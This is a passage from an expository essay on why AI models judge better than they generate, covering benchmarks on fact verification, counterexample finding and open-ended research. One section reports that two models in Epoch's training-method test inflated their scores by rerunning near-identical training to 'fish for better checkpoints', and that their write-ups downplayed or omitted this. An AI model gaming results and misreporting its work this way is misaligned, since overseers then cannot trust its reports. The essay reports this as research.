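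In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked a question, but they often still confirmed the old answer when shown it, and they confirmed the new one too. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because nothing in the training sentences marks the old answer as false, and real updates seldom do either. A model could therefore recommend the current treatment when asked directly, yet endorse an argument for the treatment it replaced.

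Frontier models show a milder version of this effect. When asked whether a song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to reject a song picked at random from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

Frontier models also seem to go through the same stages as the small ones. Davidson and colleagues tested them on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts that people write about least. They could verify but not produce somewhat better-covered facts, and could do both for the best-covered ones. More reasoning did not close the gap, which makes sense because reasoning alone can't recover an old basketball score. It did make the GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept proposed answers, right or wrong.

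An earlier study found no gap on a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model in that study had already seen those facts often enough to do both tasks. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing them.

### Listing every acceptable answer

Many tasks require all the right answers instead of one. A referee should report every serious flaw in a paper, and an answer key should include every answer that deserves credit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of production with judging in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models 240 lists of 15 words, each with a rule such as "contains a double letter". Each model either judged every word separately or listed all the words that fit the rule.

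Suppose the acceptable words are *apple*, *coffee*, *letter*, *pillow* and *ribbon*, and a model lists *apple*, *coffee* and *window*. Two of its three words are right, so its precision is 2/3. It has found two of the five acceptable words, so its recall is 2/5. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (correct words listed) / (words listed + acceptable words) = 4/8 = 0.5.

If the model stops after *apple* and *coffee*, it makes no false statement but scores only 4/7, or 0.57. After each word, it must either write another or stop, with no indication that three are missing. A model that judges the words separately doesn't have to choose when to stop.

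The table shows the average F1 scores. Reasoning was off except in the last two rows, which come from 120 of the lists.

| Model | Judging | Listing | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.567 | 0.439 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.190 |
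| GPT-5.1 | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.259 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |

The gap varied by model family. It was 0.25 to 0.34 in the Qwen2.5 models, smaller in both Llama models, and only 0.04 in Mistral 7B. Reasoning nearly removed the gap for GPT-5.1, probably because the model could test the words one by one before writing its list.

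The stopping problem explains only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues also had three of the Qwen models mark every word true or false on a form, so the models never had to decide when to stop. The models' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 but stayed well below their scores for judging each word separately.

The largest Qwen model differed in that it scored 0.714 when it labeled every word yes or no in a single reply, almost the same as its 0.718 for separate judgments in that comparison. Its ordinary lists scored 0.483. It could evidently judge all 15 words at once if the format made it consider each one. Similarly, on the mechanics problems, a new form at the end of the prompt led models to report flaws they had not been reporting.

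The models did well at one kind of production. When Chen and colleagues asked for a short program that applied the rule, even the 3-billion-parameter model's programs scored 0.999. The prompt already stated the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code.

### When most candidates are wrong

The word lists put every candidate in front of the model. A critic usually has to think of the candidates too, and most of the possible objections to a text are bad ones. The precision of a judge depends on this base rate:

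precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of candidates that are right, t is the share of right candidates that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong ones that it accepts.

If half of the objections it sees are good, a judge that accepts 90% of good objections and 10% of bad ones has a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.90. If a model instead thinks of 100 possible objections to a memo and only one is good, the same judge will accept, on average, 0.9 good objections and 9.9 bad ones. Its precision falls to about 8% and its F1 to 0.15, although its ability to judge has not changed.

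An objection in a prompt is usually there because a person thought it worth raising, so it is more likely to be sound than one picked from everything a model could think of. This could partly explain why a model answers supplied objections better than it produces new ones, even if it judges its own objections and other people's equally well.

It also explains why a model can't simply produce many candidates and keep those it approves of. Chen and colleagues had the Qwen models write ten lists, pool the entries and judge each one. The filtered lists did no better than a single attempt for three of the four models, and only slightly better for the fourth. The pools contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers, and the models were poor at rejecting their own entries that were almost acceptable.

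### Writing tests for a program

Chen and colleagues found a different problem when models wrote tests from a description of what a program should do. A good set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects every faulty one. Of 164 sets that Qwen2.5-14B wrote, 115 ran properly but rejected a solution known to be correct. One set required an error message for badly formed input, which the description never mentioned. These rejections are false alarms, like the objections that models invented as patent examiners.

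Reasoning helped less here than with word lists. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's gap between judging programs and writing tests fell from 0.274 to 0.096. GPT-5.1's rose from 0.309 to 0.441, but the uncertainty is too large to say that reasoning widened the gap.

The researchers then corrected the expected results in Qwen2.5-14B's tests by running a known solution. The share of usable test sets rose from 21% to 69%, and the usable sets still rejected about 95% of faulty programs. So the model had chosen good inputs but was often wrong about what a correct program should do with them.

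Chen and colleagues also cite a software-testing study that found the opposite of their result, with models better at writing a check on a program than at judging which checks were correct. A single check is much less to produce than a complete set, so both findings can be true, but together they rule out a general law that judging is easier.

### Additions and omissions

A reviewer can check a wrong statement because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing one to notice that it is missing. Chen and colleagues tested this difference with answer keys for questions about synonyms. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right words from others, and asked models to correct the keys.

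Qwen2.5-14B caught 86.0% of the planted additions and 14.8% of the planted omissions. The 72-billion-parameter version caught the same share of additions and 37.5% of omissions, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 unnecessary words per key that was already complete, compared with 1.18 for the smaller model. Much of the larger model's apparent improvement on omissions could therefore come from suggesting more words.

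GPT-5.1 reviewed similar keys for the word-list task, where the prompt contained both the rule and all 15 candidates. It caught 94.3% of additions and 63.6% of omissions. But it also removed words from 64.0% of correct keys and added words to 54.4% of them, so it is not much use as a reviewer. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30.3 percentage points for additions and 9.2 for omissions, and the omission figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction may be too harsh on omissions, since a model that adds an arbitrary word will seldom pick the missing one.

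Looking for omissions is therefore partly a production task, even when the reviewer has a complete text. The flaw in the Drug A memo is an omission. RPCBench's shopping requests also left out details, and models seldom noticed. In the worked mechanics solutions, the wrong steps were on the page, and models detected nearly all of the faulty solutions. The RPCBench and mechanics tests differ in many other ways, including whether the prompt asked models to look for errors, so the comparison only suggests that omissions are a large part of what makes proactive work hard.

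### Verifying without being able to generate

It is natural to think that a good critic must be able to do the job it criticizes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a counterexample. They trained Pythia-1B, a small model, on pairs of routes through a network, of which one was a Hamiltonian cycle and the other was not. They scored each route by how much training had changed its probability:

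score = β ln(p_after / p_before)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the model gives to the route before and after training, and β is a positive constant.

The model gave the correct route the higher score in 99.3% of pairs on networks it had not seen before. When the researchers had it generate routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

A model can score a correct route above a wrong one and still almost never write it, because the score is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between a route's probability after training and its probability before. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion and leaves that of a wrong route unchanged. The correct route then scores higher by β ln 10, but the model would still need about 100 billion attempts to write it. Razin and colleagues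 prove more generally that scores can separate every right answer from every wrong one by a margin δ even if training raises the total probability of a right answer by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

The same network can therefore verify solutions that it has almost no chance of generating. But Pythia-1B only had to rank two routes, where guessing would be right half the time, and it was trained on exactly that task. The score also doesn't show which link a wrong route lacks. Explaining that would take one short sentence for a Hamiltonian cycle, whereas explaining the flaw in an argument is most of the work of answering it.

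### How much of the reactive advantage this explains

The generation-verification gap explains much when a task depends on facts a model has rarely seen. In the basketball example, supplying the right score alongside a wrong one helped considerably, and reasoning is unlikely to remove that advantage. An argument that mentions an obscure precedent or experiment could help a model in the same way, though the model might also accept outdated facts.

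On word lists, reasoning reduced the gap between judging and producing a candidate to less than 0.04 for both frontier models. So on similar tasks, where a model can work through the possibilities itself, the reactive advantage should be small if the model reasons.

Patent rebuttals are harder to assess because they involve both checking and production. The model has to decide whether an examiner's objection is sound and also write the defense. The gap that PatRe's human raters found probably comes partly from the model not having to search for the objections, though nobody has measured how much.

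The gap between judging and producing cannot by itself explain results where the model had the same text to check in both conditions. Offering "flawed" as an answer added no evidence to the mechanics problems, and Self-Correction Bench put identical errors under two labels. Framing and conversational role better explain those results. The gap also gives little reason to expect an advantage when a supplied argument's main flaw is an omission, or when refuting a wrong solution is harder than solving the problem.

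## Refuting a claim by constructing a counterexample

A counterexample is a specific case in which a general claim fails. In early 2025, the best models could solve about half of a set of programming problems, by one estimate, but could find counterexamples to fewer than one in ten wrong solutions. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models answer a supplied argument better than they produce a new one, because it suggests that having something to answer isn't enough to make a task easier.

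### Breaking a wrong program

The result comes from REFUTE, a benchmark that Sinha and colleagues published in February 2025. It uses 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each one, human experts had already found a valid input that makes it fail. A model receives the problem and the incorrect program, and writes code that generates an input. It succeeds if the input obeys the problem's limits and the incorrect program's output differs from a correct program's.

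A program meant to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit can fail if it always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are one of 6 kg worth $66 and two of 5 kg worth $50 each. The program takes the 6 kg item, has no room for either of the others, and reports $66. The right answer is $100, from the two 5 kg items. The program is correct on many other inputs, so a model has to work out which combination of weights makes it fail.

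The best model, o3-mini (high), found counterexamples for about 9% of the programs, even when it could run code and see the results. Its Codeforces rating implied that it could solve 48.7% of the problems from scratch.

Giving the model a correct program as well barely helped. A correct program gives the right output for any input but doesn't show which input to try. A model could run both programs on random inputs until they disagree. If a share q of random inputs exposes the bug, n attempts find one with probability

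1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that a single attempt finds a counterexample, is one in a thousand, then a thousand attempts will find at least one 63% of the time, but if q is one in a billion, a million attempts will find one only 0.1% of the time. The models rarely tried random inputs on their own, and most did worse when told to, although random inputs did find counterexamples for another 6% of the programs.

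### Comparing 9% with 48.7%

Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48.7% solve rate from o3-mini's rating rather than measuring it on these problems. Competition ratings normally use a formula in which a contestant rated R solves a problem rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400)). A contestant rated 2100 has an even chance on a problem rated 2100 and a 24% chance on one rated 2300. A model's results may not fit this formula as people's do. The average also doesn't show which problems o3-mini would have solved, so nobody knows how often it failed to find a counterexample to an incorrect program for a problem it could solve.

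But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to remove the gap. If it is right, o3-mini could solve the problem but not refute the wrong solution in at least 39.7% of cases (48.7 − 9), even if it could solve every problem whose wrong solution it refuted.

The choice of programs matters more. A program that fails on the first ordinary input doesn't need an expert to break it, so REFUTE mostly contains programs with subtle bugs. The 9% is therefore a success rate on hard cases, and it would probably be higher on a sample of all wrong programs.

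### Later scores

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, tested whether models could find inputs that make wrong Codeforces programs fail, using a broader sample of programs. With one attempt per program, the best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded on 43.8% of them, with 52.7% on the easiest and 33.2% on the hardest. Two human experts succeeded on 93.3% in a sample of 20 problems.

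Yang and colleagues also had the models write tests from the problem description alone, without seeing any wrong program. One such test from Qwen3-32B broke 50.8% of the wrong programs, slightly more than when the model could read the program and aim at its bug. The same was true of 16 of the 19 models. Human experts broke 56.2% with one test written without seeing the program, 37 points fewer than when they could read it. The two tasks used different selections of programs, so the models' slightly lower scores when they could read the program may mean nothing, but most models apparently gained little from having a specific program to respond to.

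In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models more help. Their agent can run the incorrect program, do calculations in Python and revise an input that fails. It also gets credit for making the program crash or run out of time or memory. The targets had passed one set of tests and failed a stricter one, so their bugs are fairly subtle too. Shi and colleagues measured solving rates directly, but on problems rather than on the same problem-and-program pairs.

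| Model | Problems solved | Wrong programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 47.5% | 10.0% |

The last row closely resembles o3-mini's result on REFUTE. For DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning narrowed the gap from 36 points to 17. Being able to revise failed inputs helped fairly little, since GPT-5-mini still broke 46.6% of the programs without it. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say how much of the rise from 9% is progress, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. But 9% is clearly no longer a good guide to what models can do.

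*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) examines why 14 models miss bugs. According to a model judge, in 44% of misses the model never considered the input or path through the code that triggers the bug. In another 27%, it identified the bug but then reasoned that it wasn't one, much as some models in the mechanics tests noticed an impossible gauge reading and disregarded it. Better search would help only with the first kind of miss.

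### Reactive input, generative output

Anyone who submits a program is in effect claiming that it gives the right output for every valid input. Like any claim that every x has property P, this can be refuted with a single counterexample. The task is reactive because the prompt contains the claim, but the model has to supply the counterexample, which it may have to find among billions of possibilities. In this respect the output is as generative as in a proactive task. A patent attorney answering an office action is given the grounds of dispute, while a model in REFUTE has only the information that some ground exists.

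Refuting an argument can be much easier than refuting its conclusion. The Drug A memo fails to establish that the drug relieves back pain because it has no control group, but showing that the drug doesn't work would take a new trial. So the models that caught nearly every wrong step in the worked mechanics solutions could still be poor at finding counterexamples.

Some false claims contain a clue to a counterexample. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) created false claims by removing one condition from true theorems in undergraduate mathematics. For example, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" makes the claim false, and the counterexample is 2. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families refuted between 42% and 58% of 201 such claims.

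*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds false claims in a similar way and uses the fact that any counterexample must violate the missing condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A model that recognizes the theorem about primes therefore only has to consider 2, the only prime not greater than 2. A model looking for a counterexample to an open conjecture can seldom narrow its search this way.

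### Training models to refute

*Learning to Disprove* attributes the difficulty of finding counterexamples partly to training. Most work on mathematical reasoning trains models to deduce one step from another, but finding a counterexample means guessing an unusual case and then checking it. After training on problems drawn from 575,000 candidate false claims, a model succeeded on its first attempt 47% to 74% more often, in relative terms, than the strongest existing model.

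The wrong kind of training can do harm. Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 examples of false claims with their counterexamples. Its success rate rose from 30% to 35%, which is within the margin of error. But the share of true theorems that it recognized as true fell from 27% to zero, because it had learned what a counterexample looks like and produced one for every claim.

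Reinforcement learning then raised the model's success at refutation to about 50%, whether or not the reward included partial credit. But its recognition of true theorems recovered to 65% when it was rewarded only for contradicting the claim's conclusion, and to just 34% when it could also earn partial credit. Partial credit went to examples that met the claim's conditions, even if they did not contradict its conclusion. No example that meets a true theorem's conditions contradicts its conclusion, so partial credit rewarded the kind of false counterexample that a model is likely to offer against a true theorem.

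REFUTE and its successors contain only incorrect programs, so they would not detect a model that tries to refute every program, including correct ones. This is less of a problem than it is for written critiques, because anyone can run the program on the proposed input and see whether it fails.

### Two conjectures refuted in 2026

In 2026, AI models helped to refute two famous conjectures in mathematics. Both cases fit the description "reactive" badly.

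The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume around each point. Where it isn't zero, one can undo the map nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, one can undo the whole map, so no two inputs share an output. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced this counterexample:

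F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map F has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

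Checking the counterexample takes a few minutes of algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why finding it is much harder in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For a map of this degree, the determinant could have more than 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which must cancel. The map's three formulas have at most 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

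Tao explains the structure behind the counterexample. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so a map that multiplies the two factors can send three inputs to the same output. But mathematicians worked this out afterwards, and their explanation doesn't show how the model found the map.

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs never exceeds n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because the claim is about how fast the number grows with n.

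In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With δ = 0.014, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the plain grid's 2n only when n is above about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could have noticed the pattern by drawing examples. The model built its arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory, and outside mathematicians had to check a whole proof rather than just a short calculation.

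The model also had to try to disprove a claim that most experts believed, whereas a model in REFUTE is told from the start that the program is wrong. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America, says the crucial factor was that the model assumed Erdős was wrong and kept applying known methods until it found a counterexample.

Models differ widely in how well they look for evidence against a hypothesis. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested this with games in which a model has to discover a hidden rule. Suppose the model suspects that the rule is "even numbers" when it is really "whole numbers". Testing 8 will seem to confirm the guess, and only an odd number such as 7 will expose the mistake. The share of tests that proved a hypothesis wrong ranged from 18.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59.2% for gpt-oss-20b. Models that favored confirming tests did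 much worse (a rank correlation of −0.94).

The two refutations show that models can now find counterexamples that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. They don't show how often models succeed, because that would require counting the conjectures they failed to refute. They also don't show that refuting is easier than proving, since AI has proved theorems that people posed.

### The generative AI paradox

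Solving a problem but failing to refute a wrong solution resembles the pattern that West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, had described more than a year before REFUTE. They proposed that models can produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. A common summary is that models can create what they can't judge, but the actual hypothesis is about how models compare with people. If g measures how well someone produces a kind of work and u how well they understand it, then

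g(human) = g(model) implies u(human) − u(model) > ε

for some reasonably large ε. Suppose a person and a model both write good summaries 80% of the time, but the person picks the best summary from a list 95% of the time and the model 85%. The hypothesis holds, although the model judges better than it writes. In the image tests, the models did in fact score higher at choosing images than at producing them.

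In the language tests, West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse than them at choosing the right one from a list. GPT-4 found the choice much harder when the wrong options were subtle rather than obvious. On one set of news summaries, its accuracy fell from 100% to 19%, while people stayed accurate.

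However, a written answer only had to be acceptable to crowd workers, while a choice had to match the one correct option. The workers also tended to prefer GPT-4's answers to human ones, often because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant, so style may have helped the written answers more than the choices.

Later results contradict the common summary. Davidson and colleagues' models learned to verify facts before they could produce them, and the models Chen and colleagues tested were mostly better at judging words than at listing them. In mechanics, Yang and Wang found that models that solved more problems also tended to reject more flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.70), though Opus 4.8 solved many and rejected few.

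The comparison with people has held up better, at least in programming. Qwen3-32B was nearly as good as the human experts at writing a single blind test (50.8% against 56.2%) but far worse at breaking a particular program (43.8% against 93.3%). This roughly fits West and colleagues' hypothesis, though the evidence comes from two experts, 20 problems and a model from 2025.

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a similar division of labor between a human and an AI system, in which the author calls the human contribution "adversarial rather than generative". The system proposed reductions and ran searches, and its wrong results looked just like its right ones. The author's most useful questions included what each result had been checked against and what the output would look like if it were wrong.

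## Producing an analysis with no argument to respond to

A model trying to break a program or refute a conjecture has a clear target. Most research also requires deciding which ideas to pursue, which results matter and when the work is good enough. Models' recent record on such work looks contradictory. In November 2026, six models failed to meet one research group's standard for ordinary staff work, while a mathematician working with another model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

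### Staff work at a research group

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders scored the results against a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

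Epoch then ran a second round with newer models and again graded the results by hand, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

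A model can choose the wrong main finding. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had no colleague to ask about the token limit, which might have exposed the mistake.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If a test drops the tasks models can do, they will keep failing it however much they improve.

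Some evidence also suggests that models can succeed at very open requests. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for readers of a newsletter, without suggesting a subject. In one attempt, it produced a video with a twist ending, and Mollick judged the video about as good as a human expert's work. This is one person's opinion of one video, but the model had to choose almost everything about it.

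### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more controlled test. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

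Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement but made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, which seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share of SDPO's improvement at 2%.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training is partly random, so scores vary between runs. If they vary normally with standard deviation σ, the best of ten runs will be about 1.54σ above the average even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

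A shortage of ideas can't fully explain these failures, because models that knew about SDPO also had trouble making it work. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, scored higher than the others by partly rebuilding the method, but it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 began to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

The standard was also high, because Epoch picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human attempts to invent a training method never lead to a paper. A fairer comparison would include researchers who started from the same baseline with the same computing time.

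Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar lack of novelty when it tested agents on improving an automatically scored result. Its earlier agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused on code changes that other people had already proposed. The company cut off internet access for this test, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

### Two unpublished research questions

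Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions with no single number to improve. Each was the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far they can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables had changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

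The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the detection paper scored 1, both clear rejections. But the separate marks don't suggest that a lack of ideas was the main problem. The personas paper got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. The detection paper got 2 out of 4 for originality, and none of its other marks was higher. Researchers who worked on each of the original papers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

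The agents did much worse once those hypotheses ran into trouble. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within 14 hours, the detection agent had rejected all six approaches it considered, based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

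By that stage the agents had plenty of objections to respond to, because Kirgis and colleagues had told them to have other AI systems review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked examples. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the same basic research design.

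The criticism called for a better experiment, which a caveat doesn't provide. A caveat still addresses the criticism, so a rubric like PatRe's, which rewards replies for covering each point, might well credit a model with answering the objection. Supplying the objection saved the agents from having to find it, but they still had most of the work to do.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. But they note that the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so the rejections don't show that the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

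The study covers just two questions. The graders had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The core researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Six days is also far less than the months the original authors spent. Still, both agents left more than half their model budget unused, so more money would probably not have helped much. A repeat of the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, although Sol used up its budget in about two days.

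### How similar models' ideas are

An agent that quickly discards its ideas needs a supply of different ones. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had written 121,640 new preprints in social science, chemistry, medicine and biology. The survey asked them to rate ideas that models had drawn from their own work. In response, 6,749 researchers returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the idea was true, and whether they would favor adopting it.

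Models that answered without reasoning converged on a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect or relationship, whereas people did so more freely.

That omission could matter a lot in a case like Drug A. The most important alternative to the company's conclusion is a null hypothesis, that the patients would have improved just as much without the drug. A model that doesn't generate null hypotheses unprompted could miss this one when it is given only the trial results, yet still discuss it competently once someone else raises it. Kirgis and colleagues' detection agent did argue for a null result, but only after its more ambitious ideas had failed.

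The scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and valued probable truth over novelty, so they may have rated some good but unfamiliar ideas too low. The response rate was also low, at about one scientist for every 18 preprints. And each idea started from a human paper, so the models did not have to find their own starting point.

The study also found that automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. That would make it hard for a model to sort its own good ideas from its bad ones. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better as an evaluator than the leading models.

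Using many more agents does not seem to solve the problem. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study in which 900 agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

### Proofs of open problems

Models have produced many new arguments in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but they usually did not steer the model toward a proof or give it an argument to respond to.

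Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

People had been more involved earlier in the year. In February, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers mathematicians had found but not published. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes manual interaction with the models and says at least five attempts were probably correct. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company later moved to a simple prompting strategy. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of Astra found new results on ten open problems, using about $2,000 of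 computing in total. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much more famous problem. It dates from 1859 and is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. The 722 manuscripts are better evidence of that, though their problems are less famous.

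These successes are easier to reconcile with the failed research papers than they first appear. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If an agent had the same chance with each of Kirgis and colleagues' two questions, it would fail at both with probability

(1 − 0.093)² = 0.82.

The questions differ too much for this to be a real estimate, but it shows that two failures can rule out very little. A model can fail on most problems and still produce hundreds of new results if it is given enough problems to try.

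### Originating, choosing and grading

A model that proves an open theorem from one prompt has produced an argument that nobody gave it, so a general weakness at originating arguments can no longer explain models' poor results on open tasks. There is better evidence, from Evans's study and the two attempts to invent training methods, that models' ideas are often unoriginal. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study started with reasonable ideas, and the models that knew about SDPO still could not match it.

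A second explanation is that models are weak at choosing among ideas when they have no external check on which one works. Suppose one idea in 20 is good and a model produces 50. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and a perfect checker would find it. A model that picked one at random would succeed 5% of the time. This explanation fits the agents that rejected promising ideas after weak tests and the models that preferred their own output to better human work.

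Epoch's training test gave the models a score to improve, but it isn't a clear counterexample. Unlike Lean, which either accepts a proof or doesn't, the test produced a noisy score, and each measurement took a lot of computing. Repeating the same run could therefore look like progress.

Even in mathematics, a checker doesn't always guide the search for a proof. For its ten advances, OpenAI had the model translate each argument into Lean only after finding it. Checkable mathematics may help more during training, when a model can be rewarded for answers that are definitely right. A model can also test many steps of a proof by reasoning alone, but it can't determine that way whether a new training method will improve scores.

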